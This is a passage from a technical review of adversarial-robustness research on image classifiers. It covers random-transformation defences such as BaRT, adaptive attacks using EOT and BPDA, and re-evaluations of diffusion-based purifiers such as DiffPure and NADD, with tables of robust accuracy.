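Random rotation did no better as a defense. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to 8/255, plain PGD succeeded every time with 50 steps. It also succeeded every time with 10 steps when each step averaged over five random rotations.

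Plain PGD still works because its many steps already do some averaging. If raising a pixel value increases the loss for 70% of the filter's random draws and lowers it for the other 30%, PGD with one draw per step raises the value in about 70% of steps. Without a limit, 50 steps of 1/255 would raise it by about 20/255. With a budget of 8/255, the value soon reaches its upper limit and then stays, on average, less than one step below it. Averaging over 30 draws per step would give the right direction at nearly every step, but would take 30 times as much computation.

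In this example, if one step carries the value from one edge of the budget to the other, only the last draw determines where it ends up, and that is the wrong edge 30% of the time. Gao and his co-authors used smaller steps for three of the five defences. For the other two, random resizing and activation pruning, the original step size worked.

Averaging does help the attack when the filter is random enough. Against a filter that added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on pixel values between 0 and 1, targeted PGD succeeded on 34.8% of images when it took 1,000 steps with one noise draw each. It succeeded on 40.3% when it used the same number of gradients to take 100 steps, averaging over ten draws at each step.

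### The barrage of random transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) had already tried using much more randomness in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their filter, BaRT, has 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, changes of colour and contrast, and denoising. For each image, it randomly chooses several transformations, their order and their settings. The classifier trains on images transformed in the same way.

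In NVIDIA's article *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, members of the team report that they could reliably defeat each transformation alone, but that the transformations seemed much stronger together. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 0% under attack. With BaRT, its clean accuracy was 65%, and its accuracy under attack was 16% with five transformations per image and 36% with ten. Targeted attacks against ten transformations never succeeded. The team claimed a 24-fold improvement on earlier work, but it compared BaRT with a very weak baseline, an adversarially trained network that kept only 1.5% accuracy.

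Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX machine. The team considered this part of the protection, much as a cipher can be safe because breaking it takes too long. They also found that with ten transformations, successive PGD steps pointed in almost unrelated directions. They took this to mean that no single perturbation could survive so many combinations, but badly estimated gradients would produce the same pattern.

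Three years later, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) showed that the gradients had indeed been poor. BaRT's designers had used BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and taking gradients through the imitations. Many of the transformations have exact gradients, so the imitations were often unnecessary. Sitawarin and his colleagues could not get the original code, so they rebuilt BaRT for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked it using 40 steps of PGD and EOT with a perturbation limit of 16/255, changing only the source of the gradients.

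| Source of the gradients | Accuracy, nearly all transformations | Accuracy, only those with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly imitation networks, as in the original tests | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

Using the imitation networks worked less well than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which moves parts of a picture much further. They had also trained on unaltered pictures, but during an attack most of them received pictures that other transformations had already altered, and such errors compound over several transformations in a row.

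Even the 25% figure probably overstates BaRT's robustness, since 40 steps are few for attacking a defence this random. To find out how strong the approach could be, Sitawarin and colleagues built a new random filter from 33 transformations that all allow exact gradients, and tuned its settings automatically for robustness. Ordinary EOT reduced its accuracy on ImageNette from 89.0% to 70.8%, and an improved attack reduced it to 6.3%.

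The improvement came from making the gradient estimates less noisy. For a smooth, well-behaved loss, the error of a search with random gradients after N steps is on the order of

1/N + s/√N,

where s measures how much the gradients vary between draws. Once the second term dominates, halving s is worth as much as taking four times as many steps. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack first averaged the classifier's scores over the draws, which is closer to how the defence reaches its answer, and then used the gap between the highest wrong score and the right one as its loss. It also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into later steps. Without momentum the attack left 51% accuracy, and with momentum but the old loss, 23%.

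Under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks for evaluating defences, accuracy was still 85.5%, which would have made this filter look excellent. One reason accuracy stayed so high is that AutoAttack usually stops changing an image as soon as it fools the classifier once. Because the filter is random, the same image may not fool the classifier on the next draw.

On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the tuned filter kept 29.9% accuracy under the improved attack. This is real robustness, but adversarial training without a filter kept 45.3% in the same comparison, with slightly better clean accuracy. Adversarially training the classifier behind the random filter raised its accuracy to 41.3%, still below adversarial training alone. On ImageNette, adding adversarial training to the filter hardly helped, reaching 8.7% against 37.1% for adversarial training alone. The attack needs more than a thousand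 steps to approach full strength on ImageNette, and the researchers could run only 50 per training image.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still counts BaRT among the few defences with some robustness to tailored attacks, and cites 29% robustness on CIFAR-10. That would also be less than adversarial training achieves alone.

### Learning to ignore the filter

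Heavy random filtering makes images harder to classify, so defenders usually retrain the classifier on filtered images. Retraining teaches it to give the same answer whatever the filter does. Gao and colleagues call a classifier F invariant to a filter t if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every random draw. A perfectly invariant classifier behaves as if the filter were absent, so the filter cannot protect it.

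To illustrate the problem, they use images that consist of a single number. Inputs of class +1 follow a bell curve centered on +1, and inputs of class −1 follow one centered on −1, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier returns the sign of the input x. The filter adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. An attacker may shift x by up to ε.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Take ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

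1. **No filter.** The classifier gets Φ(1) = 84.1% of clean inputs right and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% of attacked ones. Among inputs that it got right before the attack, 0.691/0.841, or 82.2%, are still right.
2. **Filter, same classifier.** Filtered inputs now centre on 0 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, with standard deviation √2, but the threshold is still 0. Half of class −1 is already wrong without an attack. The surviving share is [Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] / [Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)], or 85.7%.
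3. **Retraining.** The classifier learns to move its threshold to 1, halfway between the new centres. The surviving share becomes Φ(0.5/√2) / Φ(1/√2), or 83.9%.
4. **Majority vote.** The pipeline filters the input many times and returns the most common answer. Since θ − 1 is as often positive as negative, the majority always agrees with the sign of x. The pipeline is now identical to the unfiltered classifier, and the share returns to 82.2%.

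Gao and his co-authors published the formulas and evaluated them for ε = 1. The percentages under attack here are new calculations for ε = 0.5. The last column of the table is also new and counts all inputs, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack.

| Pipeline | Clean accuracy | Still right, of inputs right before the attack | Right under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
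| No filter | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random filter | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random filter, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random filter, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random filter looks best in the middle column because it mislabels many inputs before any attack, and that column excludes those inputs. Over all inputs, it never does better than no filter in this model when ε is at most 1. At exactly 1, all four pipelines get half of the attacked inputs right. Above 1, the two filtered pipelines without a vote do better, but an attacker with that budget can push more than half of each class across the unfiltered boundary.

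Gao and his co-authors prove a theorem for this model: as the classifier becomes more invariant to the filter in order to regain accuracy, the robustness that the filter provides strictly decreases. The proof assumes that:

- the filter only adds θ, with average 1 and standard deviation 1;
- the classifier gains invariance by moving its threshold;
- majority voting comes only after that, with a large number of votes;
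- the attacker's budget is ε = 1.

At that budget, the system classifies exactly half of all attacked inputs correctly, whatever the threshold. If robustness means the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack, as in the paper's formulas, it falls only because clean accuracy rises, and the share of all inputs misclassified under attack stays the same. The theorem is therefore good evidence that attack success rates can make a random filter look more robust than it is, but weaker evidence that retraining makes a system less safe.

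In their experiments with photographs, retraining on filtered pictures reduced accuracy under attack even when measured over all pictures, unlike in the one-number model. They put up to six of BaRT's transformations in front of a ResNet-34 on ImageNette and attacked it at 8/255 before and after retraining. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, leaving almost no attacked pictures correctly classified. One possible reason for the difference is that the attacker in the one-number model knows the best shift exactly, whereas PGD has to find it from noisy gradients, which may be harder when the classifier reacts erratically to each transformation.

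Gaussian noise gave a similar result. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks hardly ever succeeded against the original classifier, but they became much more effective once the classifier had learned to handle the noise. The full version of BaRT took too much compute to retrain for this test.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues summarise their work in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, where they write that they found no evidence that random preprocessing protects against a white-box attacker. They make an exception for randomised smoothing, which can prove that a particular answer is robust. They suggest that randomness would be better used to choose among independent parts of a task, each sufficient for a correct answer. An attacker would then have to defeat every part, and the classifier would not have to learn to ignore the random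 choice. Some speech tasks can be divided this way by frequency, but nobody has a general method for images.

### Thirteen defences and their own adaptive tests

By 2020 the designers of nearly all new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

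Several of the thirteen defences transform or mix the input. ME-Net deletes random pixels and estimates them from the rest, and Mixup Inference blends the input with other images and combines the classifier's answers. For both, and for a filter based on an image's strongest wave patterns, Tramèr and colleagues cite the lesson that the attack should include the whole defence, especially any preprocessing. They also list ME-Net among the defences trained against too weak an attack, as thermometer encoding was.

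The noise-based detector from Gao's comparison shows how an adaptive test can include EOT and still fail. The detector rejects an image if adding noise shrinks the predicted label's lead in the scores too much. On a normal cat picture, "cat" might lead by 10 points without noise and by 9 with it. PGD raises the wrong label's score as far as it can, so that label might lead by 40 points without noise and by 15 with it, and the detector would reject the image because of the 25-point drop. The detector's designers had added EOT to PGD, which makes the label more stable under noise but doesn't reduce the excessive lead.

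Tramèr and his co-authors changed the attack's objective to finding a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same scores as a natural image from another class. The detector's designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier in that setting, and the detector caught only 17%. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and more computation caught 10%. When the attackers also averaged the new objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejected natural images.

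Averaging also defeated k-winners-take-all, a defense that makes the loss jump between flat stretches when the image changes by a fraction of a percent. The attackers found the overall slope by averaging gradients over as many as 20,000 slightly different copies of each image. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

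A random defence can also make mistakes without any perturbation. One of the thirteen, a classifier built on a generative model, gave wrong answers to 5–10% of repeated submissions of the same clean test picture, because its scores varied so much between draws. An attacker who can resubmit a picture needs only one such mistake. If each submission independently has a 10% chance of getting a wrong label, 20 submissions have an 88% chance of producing at least one. Averaging over more draws reduces this risk but makes every classification slower.

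## Diffusion models as filters

Random noise can hide an adversarial perturbation, but it also makes the picture harder to classify. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, learn to remove noise. A defender can therefore add noise to hide the attack, have a diffusion model clean the picture, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. This is a form of purification, in which a generative model filters an image by redrawing it as a likely natural one. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN purified images with older kinds of generative model.

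The closest forerunners used energy-based models, which give every image a number, called its energy, that is low for natural-looking images. The purifier changes the image in many small steps, each lowering the energy slightly and adding a little random noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) lists 54.9% robust accuracy for a purifier of this kind on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 70.0% for a version that learns the direction of each step directly. Both figures were measured against attacks that used BPDA.

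### How DiffPure works

Nie and his co-authors called their own purifier DiffPure. It measures time from 0, a normal picture, to 1, pure noise, and handles an attacked image xₐ as follows:

1. Choose a time t* and mix the image with random noise ε, drawn independently for each value from a bell curve with standard deviation 1:

   x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε

   The number α starts at 1 when t* = 0 and shrinks towards 0 as t* grows.
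2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0 in small steps. At each step, a network s estimates in which direction the noisy picture would become more probable. With β for the amount of noise added per unit of time and Δ for the length of a step, the update is

   x̂ ← x̂ + ½βΔ · [x̂ + 2s(x̂, t)] + √(βΔ) · ε, with fresh noise ε each time.
3. Give the final picture to the classifier.

The model never sees an attacked image in training, and the classifier stays as it was. On CIFAR-10, step 2 takes 100 updates.

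Given the noisy picture w, an ideal denoiser would follow Bayes' rule and return each natural image z with a probability proportional to how common z is, multiplied by exp(−‖w − √α·z‖² / (2(1 − α))). The exponential factor falls quickly as the distance between w and √α·z grows. DiffPure is thus a practical, randomised version of the filter that returns the nearest natural image, with a learned model in place of a complete list of natural images.

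### How much noise to add

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a noise schedule in which t* = 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.90, so the noisy picture is 0.95·xₐ + 0.32·ε. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps relative to the picture, while the attacker may change each value by only 8.

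The added noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without erasing what the picture shows. If there is too much, the diffusion model may turn a cat into a plausible dog. As Nie and colleagues raised t*, which sets the amount of noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. They chose t* = 0.1 for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.

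They also proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more similar. Let p(t) be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q(t) the same for attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, falls as t increases for as long as the two differ. With enough noise, they therefore become as close as the defender likes.

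The theorem doesn't guarantee that this point comes before the class disappears. Suppose the attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps. The perturbation's length is 8 × √3,072, or about 443 steps, but at t* = 0.1 the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 43 steps. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked pictures are therefore about ten standard deviations apart, and someone who knew the perturbation could almost always tell which was which. Bringing them within one standard deviation would take noise of about 443 steps per value, nearly twice the range from black to white. The gap between the full distributions of clean and attacked pictures may be smaller, because an attacked version of one picture can resemble a clean version of another. Still, the perturbation is far from gone at t* = 0.1, and whether it survives depends on the denoiser.

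A second theorem limits how far the purified picture x̂ can lie from the clean original x. If the size of the network's output s is at most Cₛ/2, then with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √((1 − α)/α) · C + γ · Cₛ,

where δ is the perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C is at least √(2d) for an image of d values. The last two terms grow with t*, which is an argument for keeping t* small. But the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where there is no filter at all and the distance is simply that of the attack. At t* = 0.1 the middle term alone comes to at least 3,400 steps on CIFAR-10, over seven times the length of the attack. Neither theorem, then, shows that purification restores the right label.

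### Why it looked robust

The evidence for DiffPure was that it outperformed adversarially trained networks in tests. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.0% on clean pictures. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture, without extra training data, kept 65.2% under attack. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure kept 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained network.

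The advantage was larger against attacks that the rival model had not been trained on. The table shows Nie and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10. The attack in the last column slightly warps the picture instead of changing pixel values directly.

| Defence | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, l-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
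| Adversarial training, l2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training, warping attacks | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

These tests included an attacker who knew the defence and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws per step (EOT). That gradient was difficult to compute through a chain of 100 denoising updates, because software normally stores the internal results of every update and memory use grows with the number of updates. For this reason, earlier tests of purifiers mostly used black-box attacks or BPDA.

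Nie and his co-authors used the adjoint method, which needs only a constant amount of memory because it doesn't store the denoising path. It solves a second equation that runs the path in reverse and computes the gradient along the way. The gradient is exact in theory, but both runs move in finite steps, and their errors can add up until the gradient no longer matches the path that the picture took.

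One result in the original paper already suggested that randomness was interfering with the attack. When the researchers removed the fresh noise from the denoising updates, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that randomness made the defence stronger, but it could equally have made the attack's gradients worse.

### The first re-tests

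Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process". A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, longer steps, so the attacker can run a shortened purifier, say with 10 updates instead of 100, and compute its gradient directly. The attacker builds the perturbation on the shortened purifier, and the evaluator tests it on the full one.

On CIFAR-10, PGD attacks with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255 reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 74.4% with gradients from the adjoint method and to 46.8% with gradients from the surrogate. BPDA was weaker than both, leaving accuracy at 81.5%, probably because it treats the filter as if it returned its input unchanged. The filter preserves the image's overall appearance but redraws the fine detail, which is where a small perturbation is found.

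AutoAttack with the surrogate gradients left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, so it was a weaker attack than PGD here. Sitawarin and colleagues had found the same with another random filter. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the choice of attack made little difference, and DiffPure still had 79.5% accuracy under PGD.

Lee and Kim ran the same check on other defences. The diffusion-like purifier whose reported accuracy was 70.0% kept only 33.5%. GDMP, a purifier from the same year as DiffPure that pulls each intermediate picture back towards the input, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. SODEF, a defence that solves a different kind of equation, is the clearest example of the adjoint method giving a misleading result. The classifier kept 53.7% accuracy without SODEF. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.8% when the attack used approximate adjoint gradients, but with exact gradients accuracy was 49.3%,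 lower than with no defence.

In *DiffAttack* (2023), Kang, Song and Li named three obstacles that had protected diffusion purifiers from standard attacks: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Their attack adds a loss at intermediate steps to push the whole denoising path off course, not just the final image. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9% with perturbations of up to 8/255, almost the same as under Lee and Kim's attack.

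DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, is based on the idea that only some of the purifier's random paths are easy to fool, and that gradients from the others mislead the search. The paper also changed the scoring, purifying each attacked picture ten times and counting the defence as beaten if any copy fooled the classifier. By that standard, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 22.7%, with a larger classifier than in the earlier tests.

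Reported accuracy under attack did not fall steadily. In 2025, Liu and colleagues computed gradients through the full purifier and reported 62.1% accuracy for DiffPure when they purified each attacked picture once. This was well above Lee and Kim's result with approximate gradients, although an attack that uses exact gradients should not be so much weaker than one that uses approximate gradients.

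### DiffBreak's corrections to the gradient

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, traced such discrepancies to errors in the code that computes the gradients. Most recent attacks use checkpointing. The software saves only the picture after each denoising update, then works backwards and recomputes the internal results of one update at a time. This gives the exact gradient with little memory, provided that the recomputed update is identical to the original. Kassis and his co-authors found and corrected five problems:

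- **Too few draws.** Averaging over 10 or 20 random draws leaves a noisy gradient. The noise kept shrinking up to about 64 draws. Their software purifies many copies in parallel and uses up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10.
- **Rounding of time.** A widely used software library stores the time t in a different number format from the one that checkpointing code may use. The rounding errors build up, and the recomputed updates call the network at slightly wrong times. On one CIFAR-10 picture, the error at t* = 0.1 was as large as the gradient itself.
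- **Different randomness on the way back.** The software has to replay the same noise in the backward pass. This makes little difference for DiffPure, but can matter for purifiers whose guidance involves random choices.
- **Missing paths.** GDMP consults the input again at every update, so the input affects the result along many routes. Earlier attacks followed only one of them. The other routes run through a gradient inside the purifier, and standard software does not differentiate a gradient unless told to.
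- **A mismatched surrogate.** The DiffHammer code ran the purifier with short steps and then computed gradients as if it had taken steps twice as long. The resulting error was again about as large as the gradient.

With these corrections, DiffPure kept 48.1% accuracy when Kassis and colleagues purified each attacked picture once. That is much lower than the 62.1% from Liu's team, but slightly higher than the 46.8% that Lee and Kim had obtained with the surrogate two years earlier. Kassis and colleagues ran only 10 attack steps and tested only 256 pictures, and with so few pictures chance alone can easily move the result by three points. Their corrections show why some later attacks had failed, but Lee and Kim's simpler method would have done as well on this test. The lower figures for DiffPure came from combining the corrected gradients with stricter scoring.

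GDMP's single-draw result also changed only modestly, from about 24% with the surrogate to 19.5% with exact gradients. The missing paths matter more for purifiers that depend entirely on guidance.

### One draw, worst of N and majority vote

DiffPure gives a different output each time it purifies the same picture, so an attacked picture has a probability of fooling the classifier. Evaluators have summarised that probability in different ways. The oldest way is to purify the final picture once. Worst-of-N scoring purifies it N times and requires every copy to get the right label. Under majority voting, which Kassis and his co-authors propose as a better way to run the defence, the system purifies the picture several times and returns the most common label.

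The choice can change the result more than any improvement in the attack. Suppose each purified copy of some attacked picture fails independently with the probability in the first column, and that the vote goes wrong when at least six of ten copies fail:

| Chance that one copy fails | Right on one draw | Right on all ten draws | Right by majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
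| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

Averaged over a few hundred pictures, a single draw per picture gives a fair estimate of how often an attacker succeeds when submitting each picture once, so Kassis and his co-authors go too far in calling it statistically invalid. But it doesn't measure how often an attacker succeeds with repeated tries, which many attackers can make. A login system may lock an account after ten attempts, but a spam or phishing filter usually keeps no record of who tried before.

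Worst-of-N scoring covers this second attacker, and the version used here is stricter than a single check of N copies. The evaluator checks ten copies at every step of the attack and stops at the first failure, so over 100 steps it can make up to 1,000 draws per picture. If each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a picture has a 63% chance of counting as a loss over 1,000 draws. Some of these losses may be due more to the purifier's randomness than to the strength of the attack.

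A vote helps most when the attack gives each copy only a small chance of failing, and it helps little when most copies fail. Repeated attempts also weaken it. In the third row of the table, an attacker who can submit the same picture ten times has an 84% chance of winning at least one vote.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ten draws per gradient and ten copies for scoring, DiffPure's accuracy under the corrected attack was 17.2% when scored by the worst copy and 39.5% by majority vote. GDMP's was 7.0% and 16.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight copies, DiffPure's accuracy was between 12% and 21% by the worst copy and about 30% to 33% by vote, depending on the classifier. Voting therefore gives the defence real robustness to this attack, but an adversarially trained network of the architecture used in the CIFAR-10 test has about 66% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

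The next table lists the tests of DiffPure in order. All use CIFAR-10 and the usual pixel budget of 8/255. The figures for DiffAttack, DiffHammer and Liu's team are the ones Kassis and colleagues report.

| Test | Gradient | Draws per gradient | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 20 | One draw | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | 20 | One draw | 46.8% |
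| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | Checkpointing, extra losses | 10–20 | One draw | 46.9% |
| DiffHammer, 2024 | Mismatched surrogate | 10 | Worst of 10* | 22.7% |
| Liu's team, 2025 | Checkpointing, with errors | 10–20 | One draw | 62.1% |
| Liu's team, 2025 | Checkpointing, with errors | 10–20 | Worst of 20 | 56.3% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | Exact | 128 | One draw | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | Exact | 10 | Worst of 20 | 30.9% |
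| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | Exact | 10 | Worst of 10* | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | Exact | 10 | Majority of 10* | 39.5% |

An asterisk marks the larger classifier, a WideResNet-70-16 instead of a WideResNet-28-10. The rows also differ in the number of attack steps, which is why the worst of 20 copies can look better than the worst of 10. The fairest test of the corrected gradients compares the two worst-of-20 rows, which use the same scoring and classifier. Accuracy falls from 56.3% to 30.9% between them.

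Kassis and his co-authors also gave the older attacks correct gradients and concluded that the attacks' special features add nothing. Under majority voting on CIFAR-10, DiffAttack matched the plain attack on DiffPure, and DiffHammer beat it by only 3 pictures out of 256. On ImageNet, DiffAttack did worse than the plain attack, leaving accuracy at 42% instead of 33%. Under worst-of-ten scoring, however, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.2%, against 17.2% for the plain attack. They dismiss this difference as random variation, but it is 18 of the 256 pictures, which is a lot to attribute to chance.

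### A smooth attack that survives the vote

Perturbations from PGD tend to change each pixel independently of its neighbours. Kassis and colleagues argue that DiffPure's random noise easily masks such changes in most draws, and that an attacker who wants to fool the classifier in most draws should spread smooth changes over larger areas.

In the CIFAR-10 example, the noise has a standard deviation of 43 brightness steps on a single value but only about 5.4 on the average of an 8 × 8 block, because independent errors partly cancel. A shift of 8 steps in the same direction across the block therefore stands out from the noise, unlike an 8-step shift in one pixel. The denoiser also has to preserve coarse shading in order to reconstruct a cat.

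Their low-frequency attack adapts a method for removing watermarks from images. It passes the picture through a chain of adjustable blurring filters, in which each output pixel is a weighted average of nearby pixels. Every pixel has its own weights, so the attack can blur strongly where people won't notice and barely at all elsewhere. It also adds a direct change to the picture before the filters smooth it. The search adjusts the weights and the direct change together to lower

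classifier's score for the correct label + c · max(D − 0.05, 0).

D is LPIPS, which measures the distance between two pictures by comparing a trained network's internal responses to them, and roughly follows human judgements of similarity. The second term applies only when D exceeds 0.05, and c sets its weight. The attack discards any result whose final D is above 0.05.

When DiffPure classified each CIFAR-10 picture by majority vote over 128 copies, this attack reduced its accuracy to about 3%. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell to 0% with all three classifiers tested. GDMP's accuracy fell below 0.5% on both datasets. DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did no better, with 0.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

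These figures are not comparable with those in the table of re-tests, where every attack keeps to the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The low-frequency attack has no such limit and may change some values by much more. Adversarial training against small pixel changes was never meant to stop it. The result does count against the main advantage claimed for purification, that the defender need not know what kind of attack to expect, but only to the extent that the perturbations are hard to see. As evidence that they are, Kassis and his co-authors offer a threshold from earlier work and example pictures, not a new study with people.

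### Does the attack steer the diffusion model?

A theorem by Kassis and colleagues states that an attack with accurate gradients acts more on the diffusion model than on the classifier, and makes the diffusion model generate adversarial images. They claim this refutes defenders' earlier argument that a diffusion model projects any input back onto the set of natural images, so an attacker could only try to evade it.

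Let M(x̂) be the probability that the classifier gives the correct label to the purified picture x̂. The attacker wants to raise Q(x), the average of 1 − M(x̂) over the purifier's random choices. The proof uses two expressions for the gradient of Q.

1. Treat the classifier's score for each possible purified picture as fixed, and ask how a change in the input x makes some denoising paths more likely and others less: ∇Q = ∫ (1 − M(x̂)) · ∇ₓ p(path | x), summed over all paths.
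2. Treat the random draws as fixed, and follow the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier: ∇Q = −E[ ∇ₓ M(x̂) ].

The two expressions are equal, and PGD with averaging estimates the second. The ordinary attack therefore does shift the distribution of purified pictures towards ones the classifier gets wrong.

The mathematics is sound for smooth functions, but it does not fully support the claim. The same equality holds for any smooth random filter in front of any classifier, including a perfect diffusion model. It therefore cannot show that the purified pictures look unnatural, since an attack could steer a perfect model only towards natural pictures and might still find some that the classifier mislabels. The expression can be read as an attack on the diffusion model and not the classifier, but an equally valid reading is that the gradient passes through both. Only the input varies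 in the attack, and the diffusion model's weights stay fixed, although the theorem's notation suggests that the attacker changes them.

The theorem doesn't establish how far an attacker can shift the purified pictures within the budget. That depends on how sensitive the trained denoiser is to small changes in its input, which only experiments can measure. The drop to 17.2% is much better evidence on this point than the theorem.

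### The defenders' replies

After their re-test, Lee and Kim built their own purifier, which runs the diffusion model several times with a gradually changing amount of noise. With eight runs per picture, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 was 55.8%, nine points higher than with DiffPure. The attack used surrogate gradients and single-draw scoring, so the purifier has passed the 2023 standard but not the stricter one. It is also slow, taking 47 seconds per ImageNet picture on a single H100, a fast data-centre processor.

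*Purify++* (2023) claimed the best purification results on CIFAR-10 after improving the diffusion model and controlling its randomness. Kassis and colleagues list it among defences of this type but do not re-test it in their main experiments.

MimicDiffusion, from 2024, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than many classifiers achieve on clean pictures after purification. Kassis and his co-authors attribute this score to the missing gradient paths. Guidance is MimicDiffusion's only route from input to output, so an attack that ignores it has no useful gradient. When they included that route and used 128 draws for both the gradient and the scoring, accuracy fell to 2.7% by the worst copy and 25.8% by majority vote, the latter lower than DiffPure's.

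The most recent reply, *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, January 2026), argues that earlier purifiers used too little noise. Its own purifier adds about 47 times as much as DiffPure does on CIFAR-10, if both use the same pixel scale. That much noise would normally destroy the picture, so NADD uses the input again while removing it. Each denoising update also pulls the picture towards the input plus a random shift of limited length. The pull stops before the end, and the diffusion model makes the remaining updates alone.

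The target is a weak point because it contains the attack. The random shift is shorter than a perturbation that uses the whole budget, so the target of an attacked picture lies closer to the attacked picture than to the clean one. Nguyen and colleagues found that robust accuracy is close to zero if the pull continues to the end, because the model then reconstructs the perturbation. Under their published formula and settings, each update moves the picture roughly nine tenths of the way to the target, which should remove most of the extra noise long before the pull stops. Much of the protection may therefore come from the steps after the pull stops, where NADD works more like an ordinary purifier. However, they also found that robustness rose with the amount of initial noise, up to the level they chose.

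According to a theorem in the paper, with suitable settings, the picture at the moment the pull stops is close to the input with high probability. If the input has been attacked, the picture is therefore close to the attacked version. The theorem also guarantees a minimum distance from the input, which is meant to keep the model from copying the perturbation. But for 38 updates, this guarantee applies only to distances below about 0.005, while the experiments used 0.75, and the guaranteed probability is about half a percent.

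NADD needs far fewer updates than DiffPure, so an attacker can compute its full gradient without approximations, and Nguyen and colleagues say that they did so. They attacked 512 pictures with 20 draws per gradient:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% | 38.7% |
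| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight runs | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 42.2% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% | 76.2% | 44.2% |
| Strongest adversarial training listed | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 39.1% |

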